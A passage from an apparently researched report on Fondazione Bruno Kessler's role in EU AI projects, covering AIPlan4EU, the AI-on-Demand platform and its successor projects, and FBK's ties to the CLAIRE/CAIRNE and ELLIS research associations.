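### What AIPlan4EU delivered

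By the time of the *SoftwareX* paper, the partners and outside developers had connected more than 40 planning engines to the library. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 194 people had bookmarked the library and there were 42 copies for further development. These figures are modest for software in general but respectable for a specialist research tool.

Much of the growth came from open calls, for which the partners had set aside almost half the budget. According to Micheli, companies and other organisations proposed 15 practical problems, and nine went forward. The project then funded 26 outside teams, 12 to extend the range of planning engines and 14 to build demonstrators. The teams' subjects included servicing wind turbines, balancing an electricity grid and organising work in nursing homes. The partners also built demonstrators for seven problems of their own.

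A company may decide not to use a tool even after a demonstrator shows that it can work. The best evidence beyond the demonstrator stage is an underwater inspection robot, for which engineers used the library to make new plans during long missions. CORDIS also lists project publications on space applications and on harvesting animal fodder.

FBK deserves a good deal of the credit for the library itself. Only three of the *SoftwareX* paper's 17 authors are from FBK, but all three are among the nine credited with work on the software. Andrea Micheli of FBK is the paper's lead author and is credited with nearly every kind of work.

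Connecting the library to the platform took longer. In mid-2022, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the demonstration worked only in a beta version of the platform. Later the partners added a ready-made planning component to AI Builder, the platform's tool for linking AI components visually. However, programmers can install the library without visiting the platform.

### AI4Europe and DeployAI

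Two larger projects have carried the platform on since AI4EU ended.

| Project | Coordinator | Dates | Budget | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Europe | University College Cork, Ireland | Mid-2022 to December 2025 | €9 million | 24 |
| DeployAI | Fraunhofer IAIS, Germany | January 2024 to December 2027 | €28 million | 28 |

AI4Europe served researchers, and DeployAI served companies and public bodies. According to Aalto University's *DeployAI* page, DeployAI has run both sides of the platform since AI4Europe ended. Spending on the platform across AI4EU, AI4Europe and DeployAI comes to almost €58 million, not counting AIPlan4EU and other projects that added to it.

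FBK (2025) announced that it was a partner in DeployAI. Francesco Matteucci, of its strategic planning office, called the platform a concrete opportunity to strengthen FBK's position. According to the announcement, FBK can now offer its own tools through the platform. No specific task for FBK is mentioned, so its part in DeployAI looks much smaller than its part in AIPlan4EU.

AI4EU had set up a foundation to keep the platform going. However, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* for AI4Europe lists a new sustainability plan and a legal entity to run the platform among the project's aims. In December 2025 the operators still described long-term sustainability as future work. After seven years the platform depends on EU grants, and the current one ends at the end of 2027.

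### A million resources and two thousand users

The catalogue grew from 193,510 entries by early 2024 to more than 500,000 by July 2025. In a December 2025 press release, the operators reported 1,022,256 entries and credited them to a community in "more than 200 countries" (AI-on-Demand, 2025), which is more than the number of United Nations member states. Later in the same release, they reported "more than 2,000 users across 70 countries".

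The small number of users is more informative than the number of resources. There are roughly 500 resources per user, and it is unclear from the release whether a "user" is someone who visits regularly or someone who once opened an account. Most of the million resources are not the users' own work. Tanvir Singh Badwal of University College Cork explains in the European Commission's *From fragmented to connected*, which Cyprus Mail reprinted in March 2026, that the platform fetches whatever people have uploaded to other sites, such as Hugging Face and OpenML. It doesn't host all of this material itself. Hugging Face is an American company, so part of the catalogue's growth comes from the kind of foreign supplier that AI4EU was meant to make Europe less dependent on.

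Badwal argues that the platform lets researchers search once instead of visiting many sites. The operators also argue that it gives small laboratories access to powerful computers and keeps tools available after their funding ends. They point to RoboCompass, a questionnaire from an earlier EU project that helps robot developers judge social, legal and ethical concerns. These benefits are reasonable, but the article's main example of a company using the platform is an imaginary start-up that helps farmers with irrigation.

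Critics have doubted whether the platform suits the companies it is meant to serve. StairwAI, another EU project, warned that existing platforms were inaccessible to users with little technical knowledge, especially small firms. A survey by Pre-PAI, the EU project that prepared the platform's next stage, supports this. *Stakeholders’ requirements* (2023), which reports the survey's 281 responses, classed 36% of companies and 67% of public bodies as "AI unaware". The "AI unaware" companies mainly wanted contacts with suppliers, success stories, basic training and coaching, and a million datasets and models are of little use to them. The project partners sent the survey largely to their own contacts, so organisations with no interest in AI were probably under-represented.

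The European Court of Auditors criticised EU policy more broadly in May 2024, finding that the EU had had little success in developing a European AI ecosystem. According to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024), the auditors' complaints included overlapping projects and a lack of checks after projects ended. The European Commission (2024) replied that building such an ecosystem takes time and that the platform "is not built in one step". It cited the 193,510 entries as progress but did not say how many people used them.

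DeployAI is now paying companies to bring their products to the platform. Under the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Open Call for SMEs to Integrate and Deploy Innovative AI Solutions*, up to 50 applicants were to receive €5,000 each in September 2026 to refine their proposals. Twenty were then to receive €35,000 each to connect their products to the platform between October and December. From January to April 2027, the best ten are to deploy their products with at least one customer each, and the customer receives €15,000 for taking part.

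## FBK's ties to CLAIRE and ELLIS

AI4EU, TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net ended when their grants ran out. FBK also has ties to two European associations of AI researchers that have no fixed end date. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, covers every branch of AI and is open to a wide range of laboratories. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, focuses on machine learning and selects its research sites, called units, for scientific excellence.

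### Two ways to build a network

CLAIRE went public in June 2018 with a vision document signed by 600 researchers and other supporters. Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek argued in *A European Vision for AI* that AI would transform societies and industries worldwide and that Europe needed a strategy for it. CLAIRE proposed a central hub, centres of excellence in different parts of Europe, and a network of laboratories that would agree on the main research questions. It wanted to support world-class groups and help those that were nearly world class reach that level.

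CLAIRE supports including every branch of AI on the grounds that useful systems need more than one. Maurizio Lenzerini of Sapienza University of Rome makes this argument on the page of CLAIRE's Rome office, writing that a new generation of data systems will need modelling, reasoning and learning. TAILOR was based on much the same premise.

ELLIS concentrates on the strongest people in one field. According to ELLIS's *Unit Trento* page, the association connects top researchers across borders and invests in the next generation to strengthen "AI made in Europe". The reasoning seems to be that leading scientists attract good students and each other. A committee of scientists from different countries selects the units. ELLIS had 39 units in 14 countries in September 2023, according to FBK's *Artificial intelligence, Trentino unit of Ellis started* (2023).

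Joining CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, is much easier. According to CAIRNE's *Research Network*, a laboratory must belong to a non-profit organisation, do AI research, publish it regularly and have its own website. It doesn't have to be among the best in Europe. In January 2026 the network had 492 laboratories and institutions in 41 countries.

Membership of a network that almost any active laboratory can join is poor evidence of quality, while a selective network mostly helps places that are already strong. Machine learning has driven most of the visible progress in AI since 2018, so ELLIS chose its field well. But an association for machine learning alone would have been a poor fit for FBK's work on planning and logic.

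The two associations are not really rivals. CAIRNE names the earlier call to set up ELLIS as one of its inspirations. In May 2021 both helped found Adra, which represents research and industry in the EU's partnership on AI, data and robotics. Many scientists, especially in machine learning, support both associations. CLAIRE's *Informal Advisory Groups* page marks all five of its machine-learning advisers as supporters of ELLIS, but none of its five planning advisers.

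Unlike an EU consortium, neither CLAIRE nor ELLIS has a grant agreement or a fixed end date. In a project profile, CLAIRE (2021) gave its duration as "no end date" and valued its funding for 2018 to 2021 at about €2.7 million, most of it donated working hours. TAILOR's EU grant was more than four times as large. ELLIS units also have to find their own research funds. The unit in Trento relies mainly on competitive national and international grants, according to ELLIS (2025). A tie to either association therefore gives FBK contacts and standing, but no share of a budget and no deliverables for the Commission.

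### Why CLAIRE became CAIRNE

According to its website, the association had used the acronym "CLAIRE" for five years without dispute before it learned that the acronym was a trademark and faced a legal challenge. On its lawyers' advice, it switched to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern". Its full legal name, mission and support for members stayed the same.

L3S, a research centre in Hannover and a member of the association, dates the name change to 1 October 2024. The dispute probably began about a year earlier, since five years from the 2018 launch would be 2023. The old name is still in use, including in FBK's own documents.

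### FBK's place in CLAIRE

FBK's main link to CLAIRE is Paolo Traverso, who led TAILOR's task on monitoring and controlling an AI system's actions. According to FBK's July 2025 *Europass Curriculum Vitae* for Traverso, he has been on CLAIRE's steering board since July 2022 and on an advisory group for planning and scheduling since 2019.

The association is headed by its board of directors, not the steering board. The directors are Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek, the three scientists who prepared the vision document. Humane Technology Lab's *CLAIRE has elected the Board of Directors for the 2023-2026 term* (2022) reports that the members re-elected all three in October 2022. Traverso's CV lists no duties for the steering board, so it is hard to tell how much influence the seat carries.

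The CV calls the advisory group an "Industry Advisory Group", which looks like a mistake for CLAIRE's term, "Informal Advisory Group". CLAIRE lists Traverso in two of these groups, planning and industry. The groups pass views between CLAIRE and the research communities. CLAIRE's rules allow each group only one member per country, which would make Traverso the only Italian in the planning group, but the industry group has two Italians, so the rule can't be very strict. Marcello Federico, whom CLAIRE lists under both FBK and Amazon, advised on language processing.

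It is less certain whether Traverso still holds these positions. In August 2026, FBK's *Paolo Traverso* profile listed his seat on DFKI's scientific advisory board but didn't mention CLAIRE. This omission is weak evidence that he has left, because the profile still presented him as coordinator of AIPlan4EU, which ended in 2023. In January 2026 he was still FBK's contact in CAIRNE's research network. He probably remains involved, but the evidence for his steering board seat is his own CV, and no source later than July 2025 confirms it.

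At least part of FBK is a member of CLAIRE's research network, which includes "FBK ICT", the information technology centre that Traverso directed until December 2020. The entry may be old, since FBK now spreads its AI research over several centres, including Digital Society and Augmented Intelligence. CAIRNE lists FBK ICT as a Green member, rather than a Gold member like Sapienza, DFKI and Linköping University. Green members can probably vote, since the Humane Technology Lab in Milan, another Green member, said in 2022 that it had a vote. CLAIRE's *Organisations* page also lists the whole foundation as a supporter, alongside national AI societies and a few large institutes such as France's INRIA.

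When CLAIRE set up a volunteer effort against COVID-19, Manlio De Domenico, then head of FBK's Complex Multilayer Networks Lab, led its group on monitoring social dynamics and networks, according to AIhub's *CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative Video Series* (2021).

### From CLAIRE to the funded networks

CLAIRE could not pay for much research, but its members could apply for EU money together. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences, a partner in TAILOR, calls the project "a proud brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative". TAILOR's coordinator, Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, belonged to CLAIRE's extended core team. CLAIRE says in *Projects & Collaborations* that it also played an important role in setting up the HumanE-AI-Net consortium.

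The connection was even closer in VISION, a separate EU project that coordinated TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and the two other networks of excellence from the same call, AI4Media and ELISE. Hoos led VISION from Leiden University while he chaired CLAIRE's board. CLAIRE also counted its members in four of these projects. The member count can exceed the number of partners because one partner can contain several member laboratories.

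| Project | Partners | CLAIRE members inside them | Members per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISION | 9 | 31 | 3.4 |
| TAILOR | 55 | 88 | 1.6 |
| HumanE-AI-Net | 53 | 81 | 1.5 |
| ELISE | 23 | 12 | 0.5 |

(CLAIRE counts 55 partners in TAILOR, one more than Linköping does.) CLAIRE had its smallest presence in ELISE, the network for machine learning, which is the field ELLIS focuses on. The division between the two associations therefore carried over into the EU-funded projects.

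TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, VISION and CLAIRE held three joint workshops, on AI in the public sector, future mobility and future healthcare. Each brought researchers together with companies and other organisations in the sector to agree on research priorities and plan further work. According to CORDIS, TAILOR used the results in its roadmap for research on trustworthy AI. CORDIS's account of the workshops doesn't describe any specific contribution from FBK. The four networks of excellence and VISION also founded a shared doctoral programme, the International AI Doctoral Academy.

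According to his CV, Traverso led FBK's part in VISION, TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net from 2021 to 2023. He was also advising CLAIRE, which had close links to all three EU projects. CLAIRE probably made it easier for the partners to find each other, but it may have done no more than that. Traverso became an adviser in 2019 and the two networks of excellence began in 2020, so CLAIRE could have got FBK into the projects. But FBK had been in HumanE-AI-Net's forerunner since March 2019, and its long record in planning was a good reason to include it in TAILOR.

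### The ELLIS unit in Trento

FBK joined ELLIS later, together with the University of Trento. ELLIS dates their joint unit to 1 February 2023, and the two institutions presented it publicly that September. Its co-directors are Nicu Sebe, a professor in the university's department of information engineering and computer science, and Bruno Lepri, who heads FBK's Mobs research unit. By September 2025 the unit had 21 members, six of them ELLIS fellows.

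Both institutions wanted stronger international links and hoped to attract talented researchers. Sebe also wanted the unit to strengthen the ties between FBK and the university, and to bring in start-ups, industry and public bodies from around Trentino.

The unit's research covers four areas. The first is computer vision, including systems that learn from images with few or no human labels. The second is remote sensing, where researchers use satellite and radar data to follow climate change, respond to disasters or study other planets. The third is language processing, where they study how to handle disagreement between the people who label data, instead of treating one answer as correct and the rest as errors. The fourth is explainable, trustworthy and cooperative AI. It includes neurosymbolic methods, the subject of much of FBK's work in HumanE-AI-Net, so CLAIRE's topics overlap with those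 of ELLIS.

FBK's share of this work is harder to judge. ELLIS describes collaborations between Trento and three other units. It attributes the work with Modena on image generation and with Tübingen on quantum methods for computer vision to the University of Trento, and names FBK only in the collaboration with Alicante. Researchers in Alicante and Trento study how human and AI biases affect decisions, and have published a paper in *Royal Society Open Science* on beauty filters and the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities.

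The Alicante work is close to Lepri's interests. When he presented the unit, he listed "social and cooperative artificial intelligence" among its subjects, and in October 2025 FBK published findings on the hidden rules of human cooperation from a study by Lepri and three FBK colleagues. According to FBK's *#augmentedintelligence* page, the Autonomous Province of Trento paid for that study. The ELLIS label may help such research find partners and readers, but Lepri's group could have done the research without it.

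The university also provides most of the unit's teaching. It runs a master's degree in AI and a doctoral school with more than 200 students, some of whom are in the ELLIS doctoral programme. Its department has also set aside money to host researchers from abroad. FBK has its own doctoral students but cannot match this alone, so a joint unit makes sense.

### ELIAS and the ELIAS Alliance

ELIAS, the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability, developed around ELLIS much as TAILOR did around CLAIRE. It is an EU-funded network of excellence with 34 partners and more than €13 million. The University of Trento coordinates it, with Sebe in charge. Idiap's *ELIAS* page gives its dates as September 2023 to August 2027 and lists FBK as a partner.

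The partners want to reduce the computing costs of AI and use AI to model climate change or the social effects of political decisions. They also hope to find better materials for green buildings. The network funds exchanges for doctoral students, helps young researchers start companies, and has €500,000 for scholarships.

According to the University of Trento's *AI* announcement, FBK leads communication and dissemination for ELIAS. This is a clearer responsibility than any it is known to have had in CLAIRE, but it consists of publicizing other people's results. FBK may also do research in ELIAS, though the announcement mentions no scientific task for it.

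The network has an offshoot for entrepreneurs, the ELIAS Alliance. The University of Copenhagen's SCIENCE AI Centre describes the alliance as an EU-funded initiative that has close links to ELLIS and began with eight groups of institutions, called nodes. According to ELLIS Freiburg, each node is meant to help local AI inventions reach a wider market as part of a European network.

Trentino-Alto Adige, the region around Trento and Bolzano, joined the Alliance in October 2026 as one of eight new regions, surprisingly late given that ELIAS's coordinator is based there. FBK takes part with the University of Trento, the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano and three local innovation bodies, including the NOI Techpark. ELIAS's grant ends ten months after the region joined, so the region will soon need other funding if the Alliance is to do much there.

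### What FBK gets from each

The two ties involve different parts of FBK. Traverso is its director of strategic planning and a specialist in automated planning, and CLAIRE gives him a place among those who propose European research programmes and assemble consortia. Lepri runs a research group, and ELLIS gives that group partners in its own field, access to doctoral students and the prestige of having been selected. The University of Trento is less divided, since Sebe is both its department's contact in CAIRNE and co-director of the ELLIS unit.

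CLAIRE was probably more useful to FBK than ELLIS around 2020, when the EU was choosing its first networks of excellence and FBK's strengths in planning and logic matched what TAILOR wanted. Today ELLIS seems to offer more, because FBK has a formal unit and a co-director there and is a partner in a network that is still running. The CLAIRE tie also depends heavily on Traverso. FBK could quickly name another contact, but a successor would not inherit his standing among planning researchers. The ELLIS unit depends less on any one person, although FBK shares the credit for it with the university.
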